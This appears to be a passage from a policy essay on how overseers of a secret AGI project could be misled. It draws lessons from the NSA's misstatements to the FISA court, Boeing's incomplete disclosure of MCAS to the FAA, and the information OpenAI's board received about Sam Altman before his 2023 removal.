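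The partner states in a secret AGI project would be in much the same position as the judges. They would hear from the project in closed meetings, and secrecy would exclude the rival developers, academics and journalists who might dispute its claims. Since employees who disagreed might also risk prosecution for speaking up, the partner states would depend on the project even for evidence against it.

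### The telephone records

In May 2006 the court began ordering telephone companies to give the National Security Agency (NSA) daily records of who called whom. Nearly all the records concerned people under no suspicion. The court required analysts to have a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that a number was linked to terrorism before searching the records for it.

The NSA also kept an "alert list" of numbers, which it compared with the new records every day. In August 2006 it told the court that the list held 3,980 numbers and that every foreign number on it met the standard. It repeated a similar description in every later report, up to December 2008. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2009) stated in an order of 2 March that in mid-January only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list, about 11%, had met the standard. The NSA had been checking thousands of unapproved numbers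 every day since the programme began.

The error surfaced when Justice Department lawyers attended a briefing on the programme at the NSA on 9 January and discussed the alert list with NSA staff, according to a memorandum by the U.S. government (2009). The lawyers followed up by email that day, and the department notified the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court on 15 January. The court then ordered the government to name everyone who had known about the unapproved numbers and say when they found out.

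The NSA's description was false rather than a half-truth, but it resulted partly from a convenient definition. The court's condition applied to "archived" data, and some NSA staff thought this excluded records that had not yet reached a particular database. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this reading "strains credulity". Because the NSA chose when to archive the records, the reading would have let it decide whether the condition applied.

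The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, gave another explanation. An NSA lawyer had drafted the 2006 report and asked colleagues to make sure that everything in it was "absolutely true", but nobody corrected it. Alexander said that the reviewers had never fully understood what the others meant by its terms, and that "there was no single person who had a complete technical understanding" of the system.

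This is plausible, because an engineer can know that most numbers on a list have no approval without knowing what a lawyer has told a judge. But Walton treated the ignorance as a failure in itself, because the government had not ensured that the responsible officials understood the process they were describing. It also made official assurances less reliable. Walton concluded that nobody inside or outside the NSA could say with adequate certainty whether the agency was obeying the rules.

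Training and software fixes had not solved the problem. Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts searched the records with 2,373 unapproved foreign numbers without realising they were using that archive. The NSA retrained its staff and changed the software, but two analysts then used another 280 unapproved numbers. In January 2009 Alexander ordered a full review of the system, which within five weeks uncovered a second automated tool that had been making unapproved searches since 2006.

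Walton wrote that the court had to rely heavily on the government to monitor such a large programme, and no longer had confidence that it would. He let the NSA keep collecting the records, but allowed intelligence searches only with the court's approval in each case or to protect against an imminent threat to life. The court restored the NSA's normal access that September.

### The internet collection

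Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, covers the communications of foreigners abroad. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), the court approves the programme for up to a year at a time and does not approve individual targets. The value of its approval therefore depends on how accurately the government describes the programme.

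Since 2006 the government had told the court that the NSA's "upstream" collection, which takes data from the internet's main cables, captured only individual messages to or from a target, plus certain categories of messages that mentioned one. On 2 May 2011 the government corrected this five-year-old description in a letter titled "Clarification", disclosing that the NSA captured whole "transactions", which could bundle a relevant message with unrelated ones.

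Judge John Bates questioned the government for months before ruling on 3 October. He wrote that the collection was "fundamentally different from what the court has been led to believe". The privacy association IAPP reports that the NSA estimated it had collected as many as 56,000 purely domestic communications a year. In a footnote, Bates said this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about the scope of a major collection programme. One of the earlier two concerned the telephone records. The other remained blacked out in the public version, according to Mother Jones' *Court Slams NSA for “Third Instance in Less Than Three Years”* (2013).

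Bates found part of the collection unconstitutional but approved most of what the government wanted, according to the legal website Lawfare. The government had reported the error itself, as the court's rules required. But in October 2016 the court complained of an institutional "lack of candor" at the NSA, because at a hearing earlier that month the government had failed to mention internal reviews of improper searches.

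### The Carter Page applications

Carter Page advised Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign on foreign policy. Between October 2016 and June 2017, the Justice Department applied four times to monitor him as a suspected Russian agent. A different judge approved each application, allowing about 11 months of surveillance in total. The applications relied heavily on reports by Christopher Steele, a former intelligence officer whose research Democrats had funded.

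DOJ OIG's *Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019) lists 17 significant errors and omissions, seven in the first application and ten more in the renewals. In one case, the FBI used Carter Page's contacts with a Russian intelligence officer as evidence against him but left out that he had told another US agency about his dealings with the officer. That agency had approved Page as an "operational contact" from 2008 to 2013, and one of its employees thought he had been candid.

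Direct questions did not reveal this. Before the first application, a Justice Department lawyer asked the FBI case agent whether Page had ever had a relationship with the other agency. The agent replied that it was "dated" and "outside scope", although the agency had given the FBI the correct dates the previous month. In 2017, the FBI supervisor who was to swear to the last renewal wanted a definite answer. An FBI lawyer inserted the words "not a source" into an email from the other agency and sent it to him. The lawyer later pleaded guilty to making a false statement.

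A second omission made a true statement misleading. In January 2017 the FBI interviewed Steele's main source, who contradicted important parts of the reports. Steele's reports cited one person for the claim of a "well-developed conspiracy" between Russia and the campaign, but the source did not recall discussing WikiLeaks with that person. In two renewal applications, the government told the court that the FBI had met the source and found the source "truthful and cooperative", but left out the contradictions. A judge would naturally have assumed that the source had supported Steele's reports. In July 2018 the Justice Department told the court that the interview did support them.

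The FBI also quoted Page selectively. It included remarks he made to an informant in October 2016 that seemed to support its theory, but left out his denials that he had met two Russians named in Steele's reports. The applications did mention his public denials, such as his letter to the FBI's director. But he made the omitted denials in conversations the FBI was secretly recording, so a judge might have found them more convincing.

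DOJ OIG found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias influenced the decision to seek the surveillance, or that the case agents had intentionally misled anyone. It also said it had not received satisfactory explanations. The agents and supervisors mostly said they could not remember, had overlooked the information or had not thought it important. DOJ OIG concluded that case agents may have substituted their own judgment of the evidence for the court's. The duty of candour is meant to prevent this, but it is hard to enforce against people who sincerely believe that a fact does not matter.

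More senior officials than usual had read the first application, but the agents had selected the information in it. The Justice Department's inspector general examined more than a million documents and interviewed over 100 witnesses to find what was missing. The department later told the court that at least the last two applications had lacked sufficient grounds.

### A document behind every fact

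The FBI introduced the Woods Procedures in 2001 to keep its applications "scrupulously accurate", after the court complained of errors in 75 applications. An agent collects a supporting document for each factual statement in the application, and a supervisor checks the file and signs a form.

If the agents had followed this procedure properly, it would have caught some of the errors about Page. For example, they told the court that Steele's earlier work had been "corroborated and used in criminal proceedings". The procedure required them to check this statement with Steele's handling agent, who told DOJ OIG that he would not have approved it.

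But the procedure cannot detect facts omitted from the application. Suppose an FBI file contains five facts that suggest a suspect is a spy and five that suggest the opposite, and the application includes only the first five. A reviewer who finds a supporting document for each of the five gives the application a perfect score, the same score it would get with all ten facts. To notice the omission, the reviewer would have to start from the file and look for facts missing from the application. The sentence calling Steele's source "truthful and cooperative" could also pass the check, since that was the FBI's own assessment.

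The procedure included one search for missing facts, in which agents had to check FBI databases for any past relationship between the suspect and the FBI. Page's relationship was with another agency, so this search would not have revealed it. When information came from an informant, agents had to show only that they had reported the informant's words accurately, not that the words were true.

DOJ OIG then examined 29 other applications from 2014 to 2019 to see whether the Page case was unusual:

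- The Justice Department acknowledged 209 errors in 27 of the 29 applications and considered four of them material.
- In another 209 places, the file lacked adequate support for a statement, although the FBI later found it elsewhere.
- Across more than 7,000 applications, at least 183 files were missing or incomplete.

Lawfare described the errors as mostly technical and pointed out that none had affected the outcome of an application. The breakdown largely supports this. Of the 205 errors that the department did not consider material, 93 were minor departures from a source document, 42 were wrong dates and 38 were typing errors.

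However, the department was judging the importance of its own mistakes. The auditors also did not look for omitted information, so the small number of material errors does not show that the applications were complete. Even so, two of the four were omissions. In one, the application said that a suspect had expressed support for an organisation, but not that the remarks were meant to provoke the police. A fact-by-fact check can catch an omission like this if the missing context is in the supporting document, but is unlikely to if the context is in another file.

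### Remedies since 2015

Several reforms were meant to make up for the lack of an opposing side in the court's proceedings. Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act in 2015, after Edward Snowden's leaks exposed the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records. The Act ended that collection and created a panel of independent advocates with security clearances. The court can appoint one of them to argue about new or important legal questions.

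In 2018 the advocates helped persuade the court that the FBI was breaking the law by not separately recording its searches for information about Americans, and an appeals court agreed the next year. The facts in that dispute were known. None of the judges who approved the Page applications appointed an advocate. An advocate who saw only the applications might have questioned the reliance on Steele, but could not have known about the recorded denials. The Brennan Center for Justice has proposed giving advocates the supporting material as well. An advocate with the full file could look for evidence left out of the application, just as a reviewer placed inside an AI company could look for evidence left out of the company's reports.

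A second remedy is to explicitly require disclosure of contrary evidence. The FBI has revised its forms to prompt agents for all relevant information, and since July 2021 the agent who knows the case has usually sworn to the application. Previously, a headquarters official swore to it, relying on the agent's word. In a 2024 speech published by Vote Smart, a senator argued for an amendment to strengthen the advocates and require the government to disclose all material evidence in the suspect's favour. The Senate rejected the amendment, leaving the duty to disclose such evidence mainly to court rules and department policy.

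The *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2024) also requires applications to support their facts with sworn statements, and says renewals should go to the same judge where practicable. The court must designate lawyers to look for weaknesses in applications that target Americans. These lawyers can recommend that the judge ask for more information, for example if they suspect something is missing.

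Sample audits address omissions most directly. In May 2020, Justice Department lawyers began checking a sample of applications for omitted material facts. The department also planned to stop telling the FBI in advance which applications it would choose for its regular accuracy reviews. Officials told DOJ OIG that the new reviews had already proved useful, but the 2021 audit doesn't give the number of omissions they found. A low count could also reflect missed omissions. If 3% of applications omitted a material fact, and reviewers checked 50 applications and noticed half of such omissions, they would still have a 47% chance of finding none.

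The public evidence shows that the government has changed its procedures, but not whether judges now receive more complete applications. DOJ OIG (2023) described to Congress the steps that the FBI and the Justice Department had taken, but did not measure the results.

Reporting problems have continued under Section 702. Goitein (2026), a critic of the law at the Brennan Center, told Congress in January that the FBI had failed to track all its searches for Americans' communications, so the true number might be much higher than reported. According to The American Prospect, a judge on the surveillance court objected to filtering tools that let the FBI select people from lists of foreign targets' contacts. If the FBI does not count these selections as searches, it can report an accurate total that leaves out much of what the court wants to know.

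On 12 June 2026, McDaniel (2026) reported in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that Congress was about to let Section 702 expire within hours. Collection under Section 702 could continue after that until the court's latest annual approval ended.

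## Boeing's account of the 737 MAX to its regulator

The surveillance court could not look inside the NSA's systems, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve every American airliner, has its own engineers and test pilots. Some of them observed the Boeing 737 MAX's flight tests before the agency approved it. Still, the FAA office that decided how the plane's pilots should be trained did not learn what one piece of its software could do until after Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, a false sensor reading caused the software to push the nose down repeatedly.

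### A new system on an old aircraft

The 737 dates from 1967. In 2011, facing competition from a more fuel-efficient Airbus, Boeing decided to fit larger engines to the 737 instead of designing a new plane. Because the 737 sits low to the ground, Boeing had to mount these engines further forward and higher up, which made the nose rise too easily in some manoeuvres. One such manoeuvre was a sharp high-speed turn that airline pilots would not normally fly but that the FAA uses as a test.

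Boeing's answer was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed the nose pointing too far above the oncoming air, MCAS automatically tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time, so a single broken sensor could set it off.

Boeing wanted the FAA to treat the MAX as a small change from the previous 737 because airlines would then save on training. The FAA grades the extra training pilots need for a new version on a scale from Level A to Level E. A pilot can finish Level B on a tablet in a few hours, while Level D generally means a session in a full-flight simulator. Boeing made Level B or lower a design goal. In the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), prosecutors put off trying Boeing for fraud and Boeing accepted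 a statement of facts as true. The agreement puts Boeing's savings from avoiding simulator training at $243.6 million.

### An addition to Speed Trim

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, traces Boeing's description of MCAS back to a meeting in May 2013. Employees worried that emphasising MCAS as a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to keep using the name inside the company but to present MCAS to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing function that also moved the stabiliser automatically.

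This was framing, because MCAS was technically part of the speed trim system but moved the stabiliser faster and for a different purpose. No commercial aircraft had had it before. Boeing had used a version on a military tanker, where it took readings from at least two sensors and pushed the nose down only once per activation.

Boeing told the committee in September 2020 that its staff had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to the FAA by name and had called it "new". The committee accepted that some communications did so. But the Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing's early briefings presented MCAS as a modification that would act only under limited conditions, and that FAA engineers therefore did not examine it in detail.

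### The redesign and the manual

At a briefing in June 2015, Boeing told the Aircraft Evaluation Group, the FAA office responsible for training requirements, that MCAS could act only in the high-speed turn, which was true at the time.

Test pilots then found that the aircraft handled poorly at low speed when close to stalling, so Boeing extended MCAS. The lowest speed at which it could act fell from about 60% of the speed of sound to about 20%, which brought take-off and landing speeds within its range. The most it could move the stabiliser in one activation rose from 0.6 degrees to 2.5.

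Senior managers approved the redesign at a meeting on 30 March 2016, at 8:00 a.m. according to the committee. At 11:16 Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, emailed the training office to ask whether Boeing could leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The official who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish that Forkner knew about it either, although the timing looks damning, and the statement of facts dates his discovery to November.

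In August the training office provisionally set Level B, assuming no significant changes to the aircraft's systems. On 15 November Forkner was flying a simulator when MCAS came on at low speed. He messaged a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that it wasn't a lie, because nobody had told the two of them.

Until then, perhaps nobody had intended the training office to hold a false belief. Two days later the office sent Boeing a draft of its training report, which determines what manufacturers must put in manuals for American airlines. Boeing returned it with a proposed deletion, which Forkner explained: "We agreed not to reference MCAS since it's outside normal operating envelope." The two sides had agreed to this, but the reason had stopped being true in March. Forkner repeated the request in January 2017. In July the FAA published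 the report with Level B training and no mention of MCAS, and the manuals pilots received did not mention it either.

### What each office knew

One part of the FAA decides whether an aircraft is safe to fly, and another, with its own staff and managers, decides how to train its pilots. Boeing also had separate teams for each. According to the Department of Justice, Boeing told the airworthiness staff about the expansion of MCAS but did not tell the training office. Boeing could therefore truthfully say that it had told the FAA about the expansion.

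The airworthiness staff also lacked clear information about MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), which the FAA commissioned from specialists at the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found that information about MCAS was "so fragmented" that its implications were difficult to recognise. Boeing had scattered the description over several documents, many of them revisions of papers about the previous 737. It had not updated the certification plans to cover MCAS at low speeds. The documents it submitted would not have shown FAA engineers which sensors MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser.

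The safety assessment was also out of date. Boeing based it on Revision C of the software requirements, which covered only high speeds. Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of any revision after C. Boeing had reasoned that the assessment didn't need revising because high speed was the critical case.

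The FAA also received only a summary of Boeing's hazard analysis. Important assumptions stayed in internal papers, including the assumption that pilots would react to a malfunction within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second:

- After four seconds it would have moved the stabiliser by about 1.1 degrees, which Boeing thought pilots could easily correct.
- If nobody intervened, the original version would have reached its limit of 0.6 degrees in just over two seconds.
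- The redesigned version could keep going for about nine seconds, until it reached 2.5 degrees.

If the sensor was still giving a false reading, MCAS could then start again. Boeing considered repeated activations no worse than a single one, because it assumed that pilots would fully correct each one before the next.

Boeing had evidence that pilots might respond more slowly than it had assumed. In November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing cited this finding in an internal document in 2015 and kept it through six updates, but did not tell the FAA, and no rule specifically required it to. A single, current description of the whole function would have let a reviewer consider the larger stabilizer movement, the reliance on one sensor and the slow pilot response together. Partner states could require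 a similar description for each of an AGI project's models.

### Boeing employees who acted for the FAA

The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work. At Boeing these employees approved documents and confirmed compliance with FAA rules on the agency's behalf, while Boeing paid their salaries. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

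The FAA had initially kept for itself the approval of the two safety assessments most relevant to MCAS. In December 2016 it accepted one and delegated the final approval to Boeing. The following month it rejected the other because some information needed correcting, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017.

Delegation is common around the world, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review did not consider its extent unsafe in itself, as long as the regulator stays involved. But Boeing's certification organisation had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers. That office covered five Boeing aircraft programmes and assigned two technical staff to each. The reviewers believed that closer FAA involvement with MCAS would probably have led to a safer design.

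The Boeing employees acting for the FAA could have told the agency what its own staff missed. One of them accepted the 2013 plan to present MCAS as an addition to Speed Trim. Another asked colleagues in December 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single sensor failure, and in June 2016 raised a concern about MCAS activating repeatedly. That month an engineer assured a colleague that MCAS would shut down immediately if the sensor was faulty, but it did not do so on either of the flights that crashed. Nobody told the FAA about these exchanges.

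Boeing's procedures required an employee with a question to try to settle it inside the company first, and to file a summary of any conversation with the FAA. The reviewers also found signs that managers had put undue pressure on these employees. An overseer that relies on a project's own staff as inspectors needs to hear from them directly.

### The case for Boeing and against the FAA

Boeing said it had told the FAA and foreign regulators many times that MCAS now worked at low speed, and that FAA staff had seen it do so in flight tests. Boeing said it left MCAS out of the manual to give pilots what they needed to fly the aircraft without overloading them with technical detail. If MCAS misfired, Boeing expected them to use a procedure they already knew for a stabiliser that moves on its own. But a faulty sensor also set off other warnings, and Boeing had not tested how pilots would respond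 to all of them at once.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote in its report that it was difficult to know whether Boeing had meant to deceive or had shown poor judgment. Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the report's main points about fragmented information and delegation match those of the international reviewers, who had no stake in American party politics.

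The FAA had chances to learn more. It asked Boeing whether the combined changes since the previous 737 might call for more than Level B training. Boeing answered that there was no precedent for such an assessment and that FAA guidance did not require one, and the FAA accepted this in January 2016. The FAA also let Boeing remove MCAS from the manual without any formal process for consulting the agency's own specialists. Staff who knew about the expansion of MCAS apparently did not make sure that the training office knew.

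After the first crash, the FAA drafted a review of how it had certified MCAS. The draft noted gaps in what Boeing had provided but identified no "noncompliances". If the draft was right, Boeing could largely satisfy the certification rules while leaving its regulator with a poor understanding of the system, though deceiving the training office would still have been a crime.

### An acquittal and a dismissed charge

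In the agreement of January 2021, prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by deceiving the training office. Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines. Prosecutors blamed two technical pilots and said the misconduct was neither widespread nor facilitated by senior management. They also took into account that other Boeing employees had told different FAA staff about the expansion.

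Forkner was not a party to the agreement. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had withheld information from him and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022 a jury in Fort Worth acquitted him of four counts of wire fraud after less than two hours. The verdict means that prosecutors did not prove those charges beyond reasonable doubt. It did not cancel Boeing's admission, but Boeing made that admission while negotiating to avoid trial, and blamed Forkner, who had no say in the wording.

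Relatives of the dead thought the agreed facts left out too much. Ryan (2024) called them "limited" in *Proposed Alternative Statement of Facts*, a filing on behalf of several families that gave the judge a fuller version. The judge, Reed O'Connor, had ruled in 2022 that the passengers were legally victims of Boeing's crime. He reasoned that the FAA would have required more rigorous training if it had known the truth, and that this training would have prevented the crashes.

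The case reopened after a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024. On 14 May, prosecutors told the court that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Boeing Company*. Boeing agreed to plead guilty that summer, but O'Connor rejected the deal in December. He objected to the court's small role in overseeing an independent monitor and to a provision on diversity in choosing the monitor.

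In May 2025 the department gave up on a guilty plea and agreed not to prosecute Boeing in return for more than $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and spending on safety and compliance. O'Connor dismissed the charge that November at the department's request, so the prosecution had produced a detailed account of the disclosures but no conviction. He wrote that he did not think dismissal served the public interest but that he lacked the authority to refuse it. Some of the families asked an appeals court to overturn the dismissal.

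### The disclosure duty of 2020

Congress had meanwhile changed the rules. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020, makes manufacturers of large airliners give the FAA "safety critical information", even about work that the FAA has delegated to them. This includes:

- how any system works, and how it can fail, if it can change the aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots;
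- any failure that the manufacturer expects to be hazardous or catastrophic;
- any handling problem that would break the rules if software did not correct it;
- the safety assessments for such systems;
- any new information or design change that would materially alter what the manufacturer has already submitted.

Manuals must describe these automatic systems and tell pilots what to do if the systems malfunction. A manufacturer that knowingly breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The Act also requires the FAA to approve the employees who certify work on its behalf and to check assumptions about human behaviour before delegating certain safety findings.

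Under these rules, Boeing could not have avoided scrutiny by calling MCAS an addition to Speed Trim, because the duty depends on what a system does. Boeing would have had to report the 2016 redesign, update the safety assessment, and cover MCAS in the manual regardless of what the training office had agreed. It is less clear whether the rules would have covered the ten-second test, because Boeing assumed that pilots would react within four seconds and might have argued that it did not expect a catastrophe.

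The Act might not have gotten the information to the training office. It requires manufacturers to disclose to the FAA as a whole, and Boeing had already told some FAA staff in another office about the expansion. The FAA would still have had to pass the information on to the training office.

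## What OpenAI's board was told before November 2023

The FAA had its own engineers and test pilots to check what Boeing told it, but the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had to judge its chief executive, Sam Altman, largely on what he and his executives chose to tell it. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. It later created a company to raise money, and the nonprofit's board controlled that company. The board's duty was to OpenAI's mission of building AGI that benefits humanity, and the board could dismiss Altman, who was also a director.

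By November 2023 the board had six members. Three ran the company: Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, and the technology entrepreneurs Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. Three other directors had left earlier that year, according to Fortune (2023). Sutskever testified that he had not spoken often with Toner or McCauley.

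On 17 November the board removed Altman, saying that he was "not consistently candid in his communications" with it and that this had hindered its work. It gave no examples, and within days it agreed to take him back. The details later came from a podcast interview Toner gave in May 2024, reporting by Keach Hagey of the *Wall Street Journal* in 2025, and evidence in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused its leaders of abandoning the nonprofit mission. Many of these sources have an interest in the dispute. Toner was defending her own decision, Musk owns a rival company, and Sutskever still had a financial stake in OpenAI when he testified.

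### Six claims about Altman's candour

**The launch of ChatGPT.** OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling the board in advance. Toner said so on the podcast and repeated it under oath. The Daily Journal reports that the directors learned of the launch from social media. This was a pure omission, and it may have seemed less serious then than it does in hindsight. An executive could honestly have thought the launch too minor to mention, since staff thought of ChatGPT as a low-key research preview and outside developers had been able to use the model behind it since March 2022.

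**Approvals for GPT-4.** OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had a joint safety board that reviewed new models and features. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's reporting, Altman told the directors in winter 2022 that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents and found that the safety board had approved only one. If so, Altman's statement was false, though he may have been mistaken rather than lying. On the podcast, where she was not under oath, Toner claimed more broadly that he had given the directors inaccurate information about safety processes "on multiple occasions".

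Around the same time, Microsoft tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India before the joint safety board had approved it. Neither Altman nor Brockman mentioned this in a six-hour board meeting, according to TBPN Digest (2025), which also summarises Hagey. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the *New Yorker* in April 2026 that an employee took McCauley aside as she left and asked if she knew about "the breach" (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #16*). The board was told a half-truth if an executive described the safety reviews at the meeting but left out the breach. If nobody discussed the reviews, this was a pure omission.

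**The startup fund.** Toner said on the podcast that Altman constantly presented himself as an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. He held no shares in it directly, but he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund the company had announced in 2021. A director overheard a remark about the fund at a dinner party in the summer of 2023, and the board later learned that Altman owned it. *OpenAI #12*, a post by thezvi that is openly critical of Altman, reports that he said the arrangement was temporary and for tax reasons. Fortune (2024) reports that he gave up control of the fund in April 2024. His claim to have no financial interest fits the half-truth category best, because directors checking for conflicts of interest would have wanted to know about the fund even if he stood to gain nothing from it.

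**The review of GPT-4 Turbo.** Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman falsely told her the company's lawyers had decided a new model did not need to go to the safety board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Hagey reported that OpenAI's top lawyer, Jason Kwon, denied having said this. The alleged false statement was to an executive, not to the board. It is less clear what happened to the model. Sutskever included the episode in a memo to the directors but later admitted under oath that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had opposed one.

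**The attempt to remove Toner.** In October 2023 Toner published a paper that criticised OpenAI and praised its rival Anthropic. According to Hagey, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board over it, though McCauley had said no such thing. Toner also accused Altman on the podcast of lying to other directors to push her out. If Hagey and Toner are right, Altman made a false statement that was unusually easy to expose, because McCauley was also a director. Sutskever also objected to the paper, calling it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a board member, and testified that he had supported Toner's removal at least at one point.

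### How the directors checked

The directors learned about India from a chance conversation and about the fund from dinner-party talk. Toner did a proper cross-check when she requested the GPT-4 approvals and compared what Altman had said with the safety board's records.

In the autumn of 2023 the three independent directors turned to senior staff. Sutskever described this in a deposition on 1 October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). He said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. The independent directors, or D'Angelo alone, asked him for screenshots to support what he had been telling them. He sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He did not send it to Altman because he feared Altman would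 find a way to make the discussions disappear.

Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon or to other people named in the memo. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why, he answered, "It didn't occur to me." The memo suggested that the directors talk to two other colleagues, but Sutskever did not know whether anyone had. He told the lawyer he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

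This weakness mattered because the case against Altman rested on many small incidents. Farrow and Marantz, who reviewed the memo and a separate set of notes by a former executive, found no smoking gun in either. Toner said Altman could always offer an innocuous explanation for any one incident. Suppose a director initially sees a 10% chance that a chief executive is systematically deceptive, and each incident is twice as likely if he is:

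- One incident raises the chance to 18%.
- Six independent incidents raise it to 88%.
- If five of the six come from one colleague who may have misunderstood or exaggerated, they might together count for no more than one. The chance is then only 31%.

The directors had more evidence than Murati's account, because Toner, McCauley and Sutskever had their own experiences. An outsider who had seen none of the incidents had no reason to revise the 10% estimate.

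### Why the board kept its evidence to itself

On 16 November, four directors signed the document dismissing Altman. Altman testified that when they told him the next day, they said only that he had not been consistently candid and that they would not explain why (reported in Lopatto, 2026). They told employees and investors little more.

Hagey reported that the directors felt unable to reveal how much of their information had come from Murati, whom they had just made interim chief executive. They were counting on her support, but Toner testified that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her staff about her part in the decision. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) quotes Toner as saying that "she didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati told the court that her concerns had been "completely management related".

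Protecting Murati does not fully explain the board's silence. Toner seems to have obtained the record of the GPT-4 approvals by requesting it herself, so the board could perhaps have described it without exposing anyone. It might still have had to consider confidentiality and the risk of a lawsuit.

### Five days in November

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered to hire OpenAI's entire staff. More than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman there, including Sutskever and Murati, whose name came first. Murati later testified that she had backed Altman's return because the company was at catastrophic risk of falling apart, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*.

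Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be contrary to its mission. Toner replied that letting it be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever testified that his own answer at that point was "definitely 'No'". Fortune (2023) reports that Toner recalled a lawyer telling her she would breach her legal duties if she did not resign at once. On 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.

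The letter shows how much the staff valued Altman or feared for the company. It is weak evidence that he had been candid, because most signers had not seen the directors' evidence.

The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it needed the cooperation of staff who could leave together for a company with money and computers. Partner states could face the same problem with an AGI project if its scientists were loyal to its director and another government or company was ready to take them in. An overseer in this position that detects a lack of candour needs options short of dismissal. OpenAI's directors could have delayed a release until they had seen the safety records, or ordered an outside inquiry while Altman stayed in his post. Either step would have required less cooperation from staff and produced evidence that did not depend on a reluctant source.

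### The law firm's review and Altman's reply

In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024, and the board expressed full confidence in Altman. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to "a breakdown in trust". It judged that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It criticised the directors for acting without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. It also found that they had not dismissed him over concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances.

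OpenAI relied on that last finding to answer Toner's podcast remarks, according to ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims ‘toxic atmosphere’ and ‘outright lying’ prompted Altman coup*. Two of the new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, made a similar argument in the *Economist*. The finding rebuts the popular theory that the board fired Altman to stop a dangerous product, but it does not answer Toner's complaint that the board could not believe what Altman told it, including about safety reviews. A director can lose trust over an inaccurate account of a review without thinking the product unsafe. The summary contains no verdict on any of the six claims.

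OpenAI did not publish a full report. The *New Yorker* reported that directors received the findings in oral briefings. Altman said he believed that everyone who joined the board after his return had received these briefings. An unnamed person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie", so it is disputed what the new board knew about the old board's complaint.

At the trial in May 2026, Altman said he felt bad about the "misunderstandings" with the board. Under cross-examination he said he doubted that the board had dismissed him only over his candour, and pointed out that "they asked me to come back the next morning", the Daily Journal reports. OpenAI argued that Musk was mainly trying to damage a competitor. The jury took less than two hours to side with OpenAI, whose lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The jury did not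 have to decide whether Altman had misled his board. Musk said he would appeal.

### What the board can learn now

In 2024 the new board made changes that could bring it information Altman had not selected. It set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors and tightened the conflict-of-interest policy, which is directly relevant to the startup fund. In May it created a Safety and Security Committee to advise it on the risks of powerful AI. Altman was one of the first members and left the committee in September.

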